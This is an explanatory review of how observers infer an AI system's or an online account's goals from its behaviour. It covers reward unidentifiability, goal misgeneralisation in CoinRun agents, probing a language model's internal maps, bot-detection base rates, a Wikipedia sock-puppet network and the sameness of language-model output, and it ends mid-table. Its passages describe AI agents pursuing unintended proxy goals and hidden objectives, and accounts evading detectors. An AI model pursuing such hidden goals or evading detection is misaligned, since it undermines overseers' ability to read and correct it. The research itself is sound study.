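A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour in any environment can rule it out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this case aside, along with differences that only affect the reward's units, such as counting in cents instead of dollars.

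The other three mice do have different preferences, and changing the corridor would reveal them. If someone walled off the left end, the mouse that only likes the left end would have no preference between the two remaining squares. The mouse that dislikes the right end would stay in the middle, and the one that likes both ends would run right. But a record of a mouse running left in the original corridor, however long, would not show which mouse it was.

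### Wanting something, or wanting the reverse and failing

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that a system pursues its reward perfectly, or with only random errors. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that the relation between people's preferences and their behaviour can be very complicated, so these assumptions are wrong in most situations.

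Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent's reward without assuming that the agent is rational. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, which the planner and reward produce together. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour from it.

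An account that posts every new vacancy in the same template could have any of these combinations:

| How the account chooses | Its reward | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the template, 0 for anything else | It wants to post vacancies |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the template, 0 for anything else | It wants not to post them, and fails every time |
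| Follows the template whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It follows a rule and wants nothing |

Most people would reject the idea of an account that keeps failing not to post. An obvious justification is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

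1. Given any planner and reward, a short extra program applies one to the other and produces the policy. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that explains it.
2. Given the policy, another short program produces each of the three combinations in the table.
3. Each combination is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation.

Simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite in less artificial cases either. Suppose the account has the goal of filling vacancies and pursues it sensibly. An account with the goal of keeping them empty would behave identically if it always did what a sensible account with the opposite goal would do. The two descriptions differ by only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so neither is much simpler than the other. MacDermott and colleagues' score has a similar limitation, since it is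 equally high for a mouse that always finds the cheese and one that always flees it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is usually more complex than these odd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner for those people would have to include such details, while a rule that lists their choices does not have to identify which ones were mistakes.

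Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation, so more data would not resolve this ambiguity. Their result does depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right explanation was the shortest. They consider such a language unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

People still often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For a system that someone built or trained, its history also provides evidence. The makers of a job-posting program would probably have discarded a version that always acted against its own objective. The explanation that the program follows a rule and has no objective is harder to dismiss, and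 for a simple template program it is probably correct.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a related objection to coherence arguments, which are meant to show that a system that avoids certain self-defeating choices must act as if it were maximising a utility function. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the course of events the behaviour leads to and 0 to every other. Not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the existence of such a function doesn't show that a system has a goal.

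*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker connection, a pressure towards goals.

Another reply is to limit what the utility function may refer to. Suppose a mouse runs along a corridor with cheese at one end, and before each run one of ten lamps lights up. Five lamps mean the cheese is on the left, and five mean it is on the right. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, fixed rules that match each lamp with a turn. If a utility function may refer to lamps and turns, every rule maximises some utility function, as Shah says. If it may refer only to whether the mouse gets the cheese, and must prefer one result to the other, only two rules fit, which are always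 going to the cheese and always avoiding it. The claim that the mouse maximises utility then excludes the other 1,022 rules, including the most monotonous ones, such as always turning left.

A penalty for long descriptions similarly favours "It wants the cheese" over a longer list of ten lamps with a turn for each. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because here the observer has already fixed the planner by assuming that the mouse makes whichever turn it values most.

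Either method gives the claim some content, but that content comes from the observer's choice of what to leave out. For example, a mouse that wants to turn left at five particular lamps and right at the others would appear to have no goal.

### When the record is too narrow to separate two goals

Even a short list of sensible goals may contain two that fit a narrow range of behaviour equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents became good at reaching it.

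The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. Under their formal definition, the system must score badly on the intended reward and, in Orseau and colleagues' comparison, a mixture of goals must predict its behaviour better than a mixture of rules.

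In training, successful agents finished every level in the same way, beside the wall with the coin. An agent whose objective was to reach the end would be as likely to do this as one whose objective was to get the coin, so the likelihood ratio for each level is about 1. It would still be about 1 after 100,000 levels. The agents' consistent success was good evidence that they had learned to finish a level, but almost no evidence of why they went to the right.

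The trainers were in a better position than most observers because they had written the reward, but they still could not assume that it was the agent's objective.

Even the results of tests with a moved coin can be misread. In one replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that ignored coins and chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. Someone who saw only the first figure might think the agent was looking for coins, but *CoinRun* suggests that it may have done slightly better than the program only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. In Langosco and colleagues' own tests, the agents ran past the coin to the end less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so they may still have been weakly attracted to it.

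Some test levels are more informative than others. Suppose an agent seeking the coin would get it 95% of the time (an invented figure), and an agent seeking the end of the level would get the coin by accident 55.5% of the time. Missing the coin is about nine times as probable for the agent seeking the end as for the one seeking the coin, while collecting it is less than twice as probable for the agent seeking the coin as for the one seeking the end.

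Langosco and colleagues also considered a third goal, which was to move towards a tall wall facing left. Further experiments favoured moving right over this explanation. Their other agents had learned different substitutes for the intended goal:

- An agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the line to get there.
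- An agent rewarded for opening chests with keys trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

Making the training environment more varied helped in CoinRun. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the tests. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. Training changes the agent, whereas an observer usually wants to learn about the agent as it is. But training and observation both need situations in which the two goals require different actions.

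### What an observer can learn from more environments

Amin and Singh showed how much an observer could learn by choosing the situations. Suppose an experimenter can decide where every action leads. She can find out which of two situations a system prefers by letting it stay in one or move to the other. A single experiment can compare many pairs, so a knock-out tournament among 100 situations finds the one the system most prefers in seven rounds, and a second tournament finds the one it least prefers.

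For each remaining situation, the experimenter then offers the system a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst situations. If the system is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best, the situation is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each new experiment halves the range of values the situation could have. Unless the system has no preferences, she can therefore recover the whole reward to any precision, apart from the choice of units.

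Real experimenters have less power than this. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With randomly generated mazes, it was 0.97 at best.

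Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reached a similar result for systems that deliberately keep some randomness in their actions. An observer can recover their reward, up to a constant, by watching them pursue it with two different degrees of patience or in sufficiently different environments.

These results answer the worry about the mouse in the corridor but not Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the results depend on knowing how the system turns its reward into actions. Amin and Singh's method assumes that the system behaves optimally in every maze. Arghal and colleagues, who tested a language model in grid worlds, think the assumptions needed to identify a goal this way are unlikely to hold for language models.

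In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) found limits on predicting what a system will do in new circumstances, even when an observer already knows its goal. They assumed that the system always does what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the circumstances where it learned.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It learned that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so it prefers B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Two different beliefs about how the body works are both consistent with everything the AI has seen:

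| Patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, if the first belief is right | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, if the other belief is right | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first belief will keep choosing B, while one with the second will switch to A. Both have the same objective, which is for the patients to get better, and both behaved identically in training. An observer who saw the second AI switch might wrongly conclude that its objective had changed.

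Bellot and colleagues calculated when an observer can rule out a choice. In this example, one can be sure that the AI will not choose A only if

P(new blood pressure, B works) + P(new blood pressure, A fails) − 1 > 0

where both probabilities come from training, with every patient receiving B in the first case and A in the second. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, so A remains possible. The corresponding figure for ruling out B is −0.8.

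The formula also shows why a narrow record is a problem. Neither probability can be larger than the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, so the sum can be positive only if more than half of them had it. If none had it, the sum is −1, the lowest possible value, and the training record gives no information about which treatment the AI will choose. Observations from several environments can narrow the possibilities. But if the observer knows only that the blood pressure mechanism has changed, and not how, no record of behaviour can rule out any choice.

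Prediction is even harder when the objective is hidden. Suppose the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the official measure. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choices in the new circumstances. If the AI's notion agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure is good, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82, which are slightly less informative than when the goal was known. Someone who suspects a hidden objective usually can't put a number on this agreement.

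### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen, rather than an objective property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments concern extreme cases for MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score. If there is no cheese in a grid, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so random wandering looks the same as a search. The same is true if the mouse is looking for a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. MEG appears to give zero in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest score available, so every mouse is equally goal-directed. But zero seems the right score for a measure of evidence, because if nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, its movements can't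 show whether it wants cheese.

Granularity is a more serious problem. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to choose between a goal, such as getting cheese, and a more detailed version of it, such as getting cheddar.

MEG can sometimes distinguish the two. Suppose a mouse always runs to the cheese, and the cheese is always cheddar. "It wants cheese" and "it wants cheddar" both get the maximum score, 0.69. If half the trials use brie and the mouse still always runs to it, "it wants cheese" still scores 0.69, but "it wants cheddar" drops to 0.35 because it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance in the brie trials. More varied trials also resolved the ambiguity in CoinRun. They can't rule out every alternative, though, because an objective can always include a detail that no trial has covered, such as wanting cheese only until next year.

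MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that MEG identifies a system's one true goal, and they accept that the score depends on the observer's choices. But two observers who choose the same variables and the same goal will get the same score, just as two people who measure a train's speed from the same platform will get the same speed. The observers may still disagree about which goals are worth testing, and MEG provides no way to settle that disagreement.

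Rajcic and Søgaard's practical objection may matter more for AI systems that work among people and other AI systems. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to distinguish these explanations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

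### What researchers can learn by looking inside

These problems arise in practice with GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes picked up a useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grids. Its reward might have given keys some value, or it might have depended only on reaching the goal square, with a planner that was easily diverted. Either combination of reward and planner could produce the same moves.

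In other grids, where the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded in every run. When the key was useless but lay on one of two equally short routes, the model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids with no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would explain where the attraction came from, but it wouldn't settle whether to count it as a goal or a mistake.

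They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a grid) to read what the model represented at each position. The best probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. Its estimates of where the model and the goal were located were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the model made a bad move because it was not trying to reach the goal or because it was mistaken about where things are. The maps make it possible to test this. On average across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the model's own map. An observer of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI would need this kind of evidence about its beliefs.

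The figure probably overstates how much mistaken beliefs explain, because an inaccurate map will make some bad moves look good by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than they matched the map (about 87% compared with 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the method, which reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions, the map explained more of the moves than the real grid did. But this is weak support for their explanation, because a looser map will always fit more moves.

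The probes also recovered part of the model's plans. After the model had reasoned about a grid, a probe could predict its next move 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe could predict the next five moves at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The probes weren't used to detect keys, so these results don't show why the model went after them.

A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use. To check whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions the probes had read from, did not change the model's choice of moves. The choice changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain other points in the text. This makes it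 hard to say whether the maps they decoded guided the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal has a recognisable internal form, because different systems may implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result doesn't show that probes of activations will also fail, because the test used the raw weights of very simple networks, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of classifier might explain the failure.

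A system may also contain more than one candidate for its goal. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the component that chose actions and the component that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. The first had learned to move right, and the second had learned to value a location. Someone who examined only the reward estimates might have named the wrong goal.

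A representation of something also doesn't show whether a system has the objective of reaching it. A model avoiding the goal square would need to represent the square's location, as would a model seeking it, so a probe might find the same map in both. Researchers would still have to watch which way each model moved to tell them apart.

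## How often are narrow accounts innocent and purposeful accounts broad?

Online accounts can help show how often it is wrong to infer a fixed objective from a narrow range of behaviour, because researchers have labelled thousands of them and investigators have sometimes worked out who was behind them. A person with nothing to hide may write about one subject in a few stock phrases, while someone with an agenda may edit articles on many unrelated subjects.

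### What a flag is worth when most accounts are human

Clark and colleagues' rule flags accounts whose text is unusual by human standards. In the researchers' own sample, it flagged 90.32% of automated accounts and 4.79% of human ones. The chance that a flagged account is automated can differ from 90%, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are automated.

About a quarter of the accounts in the sample were automated. The published figures imply that the rule flagged 224 of 248 automated accounts and 36 of 752 human ones, so 86% of the flagged accounts were automated.

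The base rate on Twitter as a whole was probably lower, though nobody outside the company could check. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, note that Twitter put bots at under 5% of its "monetizable" users while Elon Musk, who was negotiating to buy the company, said there were far more. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 accounts are automated:

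- The rule flags 90.32% of the 500 automated accounts, which is about 452.
- It flags 4.79% of the 9,500 human accounts, which is about 455.

Only half of the 907 flagged accounts are automated. A flag is still strong evidence of automation, with a likelihood ratio of about 19, but the odds before the flag were 1 to 19, so the flag only raises them to even.

On the second collection of accounts, where the rule caught 86% of the automated accounts and flagged 22% of the human ones, the same calculation gives 430 correct flags and 2,090 false alarms. Only 17% of the flagged accounts would then be automated. The results for other base rates are:

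| Share of all accounts that are automated | Share of flagged accounts that are automated (90.32% caught, 4.79% false alarms) | Share of flagged accounts that are automated (86% caught, 22% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 4% |
| 5% | 50% | 17% |
| 15% | 77% | 41% |
| 25% | 86% | 57% |

All these figures are for automation, and accounts with a hidden purpose are presumably rarer. If one in five automated accounts had a hidden purpose (an invented figure), and the rule flagged them as often as it flags weather bots, they would make up only about 10% of flagged accounts at a 5% base rate of automation.

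### What wrong labels do to error rates

The 17% is probably too low, because many of the accounts counted as false alarms in the second collection may really have been automated. Its creators set up decoy accounts on Twitter and classed the accounts that followed them as automated, but the accounts they classed as human could include bots that Twitter permits.

If the rule correctly flagged one of those bots, the study recorded a false alarm. Such bots also distorted the rule, because its standard for normal writing comes from the accounts labelled human. The first effect alone could be large. If a fifth of the "human" accounts were really bots, and the rule worked as well as in the first sample, it would appear to flag about 22% of humans (0.2 × 90.32% + 0.8 × 4.79%).

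Accuracy rose after the researchers coded accounts by hand, which supports this explanation. But accuracy here means the chance that a randomly chosen automated account looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one. That doesn't translate directly into a false-alarm rate, so we can't say how far above 17% the true figure is.

Poor data can also make a detector look better than it is. Hays and colleagues examined the collections that most researchers use to test bot detectors. In one popular collection, a single yes-or-no question, whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", separated bots from people with 98% accuracy, almost as well as a deep neural network. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so they had all used the word. The bots included accounts that spammed job offers, along with the Rome election retweeters and the Amazon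 advertisers that researchers had used to test digital DNA.

Two or three such questions gave 91% accuracy on the collection built with decoy accounts, and an important one was when the account was created. Few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when the researchers started collecting them, probably because Twitter kept suspending older ones.

Hays and colleagues then trained classifiers on all but one of the collections and tested them on the one left out. For six of the ten collections, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on bots and on humans) was between 52% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The better results mostly came from collections that shared data or methods with those used for training. These classifiers used only counts, such as the number of followers or tweets, so the experiment is not direct evidence about vocabulary. But it is a good reason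 not to assume that an error rate measured on one set of accounts will hold for another.

### Innocent accounts that look suspicious

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, audited Botometer, the bot detector social scientists used most at the time. It scores each account from 0 to 1 based on its profile, activity, contacts and content. They chose accounts that should have been easy to classify, including members of the United States Congress and the German parliament and self-declared bots, and added a set of accounts labelled by Botometer's makers. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019.

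If 15% of accounts were bots and the tool used a cut-off of 0.76, as in an earlier study, 41% of the accounts it flagged would be human. It would also miss about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that it would wrongly flag only about 2.5% of human accounts, a lower false-alarm rate than that of Clark and colleagues' rule. Many of the flagged accounts would still be human because the tool would catch so few bots. For the German politicians and the new bots, 76% of the flagged accounts would be human.

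Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians might really have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 whom the tool had wrongly flagged as bots and found one who had, by setting her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well. Most of the others had been inactive. This suggests one innocent cause of narrowness, since an account that hardly posts has little chance to show variety. The evidence is indirect, though, because Botometer combines many features and doesn't test narrowness alone.

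The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians and 27.2% of the new bots scored above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another. A later version of Botometer performed better overall, although Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought some of the problems remained.

Expertise can narrow vocabulary too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, compared Reddit forums and Telegram channels during recent wars and diplomatic crises. They measured lexical diversity as the type-token ratio in a moving window of 500 words, which removes most of the effect of text length. The military affairs forum r/CredibleDefense scored lower than large general forums such as r/worldnews. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to the narrower vocabulary of the forum's subject.

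Intel Slava, a pro-Russian channel, had the least diverse vocabulary of the English-language Telegram channels. It also posted in sharp bursts and shared many phrases with other channels. This fits the suspicion that a limited vocabulary goes with propaganda, but a cut-off that flagged Intel Slava would also have flagged ordinary Reddit users, whose forums scored lower than the Telegram channels, apparently because their comments were short. Another pro-Russian channel, Rybar, scored high because it writes in Russian, where each word takes many forms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single indicator is enough.

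### Accounts with a purpose and a wide range

In August 2025 the *Signpost*, a newspaper written by and for Wikipedia's editors, published Grnrchst's investigation *The article in the most languages*. David Woodard, a little-known artist, had articles in 335 languages, a record previously held by a country. Grnrchst traced nearly all of these articles to a promotional network of as many as 200 accounts, along with many anonymous internet addresses.

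Between December 2021 and June 2025, 183 accounts each created one article about Woodard, each in a different language. Each account followed the same routine: it created a user page with a single picture, made dozens of minor edits to unrelated articles, created the article on Woodard, made a dozen or so more minor edits, and stopped editing.

Suppose one of these accounts made 40 minor edits before the article and 12 after it, each on a different topic. Its effective number of topics would be 53, and the article would make up less than 2% of its edits. Wikipedia's usual note about single-topic accounts would not apply to it. Grnrchst still calls these accounts "single-purpose", and the term fits because their scattered edits served a common aim.

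The network was narrow in the result its accounts shared and in the order of their actions, but an observer could see this only by comparing the accounts. It went unnoticed for years, until its articles appeared in too many languages to ignore. Of the 335 articles, Grnrchst found only six that independent editors had created.

A promoter can also do useful work. One of the earlier accounts wrote articles on Czech artists that Grnrchst considered a real improvement to Wikipedia, and between 2017 and 2019 it also created articles on Woodard in at least 92 languages. Grnrchst came to believe that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network. A later Wikipedia investigation confirmed the connections between the accounts.

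A shared topic is much weaker evidence than a shared result. Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues looked for covert campaigns among 1,988 people and internet addresses that had edited 48 Wikipedia pages about Ukraine (*Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, 2024). They did the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks online manipulation. Wikipedia had blocked 855 of the editors, most often for sock-puppetry, in which one person uses several accounts to deceive others.

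The researchers used a language model to turn the meaning of each edit into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each editor and grouped editors with similar averages. Most of the 176 resulting clusters reflected a page or a topic. The clusters did not separate blocked editors from the rest, even though the researchers had adjusted their method to favour clusters of editors with the same block status.

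One cluster contained editors who were fighting over whether to write "Ukraine" or "the Ukraine". People on opposite sides of an argument edit the same sentences and use the same words, so a method that groups editors by content can put people with opposite goals in the same cluster.

Six small clusters were exceptions, containing groups of accounts that one person controlled or seemed to control. In one, edits from seven anonymous addresses in the same range all removed a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, the airliner that Russian-controlled forces shot down over Ukraine in 2014. The edits were almost identical, and separate people are much less likely to make such similar edits by chance than to share an interest in the same war.

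Known sock-puppets made up at most 60% of any cluster, compared with 16% of all editors in the study. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the clusters were small and 60% was the highest share among 176 of them. Prieto Chavana and colleagues recommend using very high similarity to choose accounts for Wikipedia's own investigators to examine more closely.

### The human range as a band

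A promoter who knows that investigators look for narrow accounts can add variety, but may add too much. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) found that simulated bots made to resemble people became more varied than people, with a normalised entropy (entropy as a share of its maximum) near 1, compared with 0.8 for real users.

It is therefore better to think of human variety as a band than as a minimum. Suppose people and bots were distributed as follows, with invented figures:

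| Variety of the account | Share of people | Share of bots | Likelihood ratio for a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the usual human range | 5% | 40% | 8 |
| Within it | 90% | 30% | 1/3 |
| Above it | 5% | 30% | 6 |

A detector that flagged only narrow accounts would miss the 30% of bots above the range, and might treat their variety as a sign that they were human. Clark and colleagues' rule avoids this mistake because it flags accounts both below and above the range.

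Text from language models can also have a more varied vocabulary than text by people. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 texts by language models with 240 by people. On a moving-window measure of variety, the models averaged 43.0 and the people 38.5, a gap of more than two standard deviations. The models also repeated words at close range less often. But the most varied human text scored higher than the average model text, so high variety in a single text doesn't prove that a machine wrote it.

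### Detecting bots that use language models

Language models make varied text easy to produce. Ferrara's *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023) says early detectors looked for repetitive content, frequent posting and odd patterns of followers. Even then, some bots could evade them by posting more diverse content, and some real users behaved like bots. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) says human-like text has made traditional content-based detection ineffective.

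Some repetition may still show up in a large enough sample. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had language models imitate politically active Twitter users and measured lexical diversity across increasingly large sets of tweets. With enough tweets, the models' diversity fell below that of people. The gap was smaller when the models had seen examples of real tweets, and a large version of Google's Gemini came closer to people than a small one. A careful operator could probably reduce the gap further.

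Recent detectors combine vocabulary or style with other evidence. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, built one that uses three kinds:

- **Profile:** the account's name, description, creation date, numbers of followers and similar details.
- **Actions:** the sequence of original posts, reposts and replies, including how far a computer can compress it. A repetitive sequence compresses more.
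- **Tweets:** scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote the text.

They tested it on one collection of real accounts and one that came from a simulation. They also tested each kind of evidence alone, and an earlier detector based on digital DNA:

| Evidence used | Accuracy on real accounts | Accuracy on simulated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
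| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Digital DNA | 82.0% | 53.0% |

The profile alone worked as well as all the information combined, or slightly better. Repetition in an account's actions still helped with the real accounts but was barely better than chance on the simulated ones.

The success of the profile data may partly be another "earthquake" effect. The human accounts in the real collection came from several older collections, some from 2017 and 2018, while the bots used language models and so were probably active later. A classifier given creation dates and follower counts might learn to tell the collections apart, and Wang and colleagues' results don't rule this out.

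The base rate matters here too. The test on real accounts used equal numbers of bots and people. Judging from its scores, the detector caught 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people. If only 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, a quarter of the flagged accounts would be human. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four mistakes, and the true rate could easily be twice as high.

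*CSC* (2026) presents a detector designed for accounts whose signals conflict, and reports both its accuracy and how well calibrated its scores are. If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the accounts that it rates as 70% likely to be bots are bots. Calibration holds only for populations like the one in the test. If a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of bots and people, a score of 95% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. On a network where 5% of accounts are bots, the same score means a 50% chance that the account is a bot.

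Other researchers now look for coordination between sources instead of trying to decide whether a machine wrote a particular text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis combine lexical diversity with bursts of posting, shared phrases and similarity of meaning. This approach would suit a campaign like the one on Wikipedia, where each account looked varied but the group did not. But sources can also resemble each other for innocent reasons. During the war in Ukraine, "president donald trump" was one of the phrases that the English-language Telegram channels shared most. Pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian channels both used it because they were covering the same news.

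## What makes a language model's output narrow?

A bot that runs on a language model inherits the model's writing habits. If the model uses the same phrases for every user, a charity's posts and a fraudster's may be equally repetitive, and the repetition will reveal little about what either of them wants. Whether the repetition is a sign that the model has an objective of its own depends on what causes it, because training can narrow a model's output in several ways that don't require the model to pursue anything.

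### How similar the outputs are

Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, reviewed 44 studies of how AI-generated text differs from human writing. Nearly all the studies that compared lexical diversity, or how varied the vocabulary is, found less of it in the AI text. Two found more, as did the comparison described earlier. The evidence is somewhat dated, since 25 of the studies used GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Also, 40 of the studies looked at English, and only 9 tried more than one wording of the prompt.

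Two answers can also express the same idea in different words, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers by meaning in *Artificial Hivemind*. They represented each answer as a list of numbers, as the study of Wikipedia's Ukraine pages did with edits. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Each of 25 models answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

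In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) got almost the same figure, 0.805, from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they questioned what it means, because answers to the same prompt have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers share a topic, a length and a style. A score of 0.8 looks extreme when compared with answers to unrelated prompts, which score about 0.11. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

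To count the ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23 across all the answers, some of which offered several metaphors, and 1.86 among the 617 that gave just one. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

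People might converge on the river too, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell how much of the sameness is peculiar to machines. And if models from three companies all favour the river, an observer can learn almost nothing from that choice about what any one of them is trying to do.

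### How a reward changes a model's output

A language model begins as a base model, which learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for better answers. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best possible policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if a thousand others are nearly as good.

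With the penalty, training aims to maximise

average reward − *t* × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

where *t* is the strength of the penalty and both averages use the new probabilities. At the best solution, *r* − *t* ln(new/old) must be the same for every answer, where *r* is the answer's reward. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives

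new probability = old probability × exp(*r*/*t*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the first earns a reward, which is 1, and *t* is 0.5. The first answer's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, which gives 3.69. The three numbers now add up to 4.19, so the first answer's new probability is 3.69/4.19, or 0.88. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.45 nats, and the effective number of answers from 2.80 to 1.56. Other rewards and penalties give different results:

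| Rewarded answer | *t* | New probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of answers |
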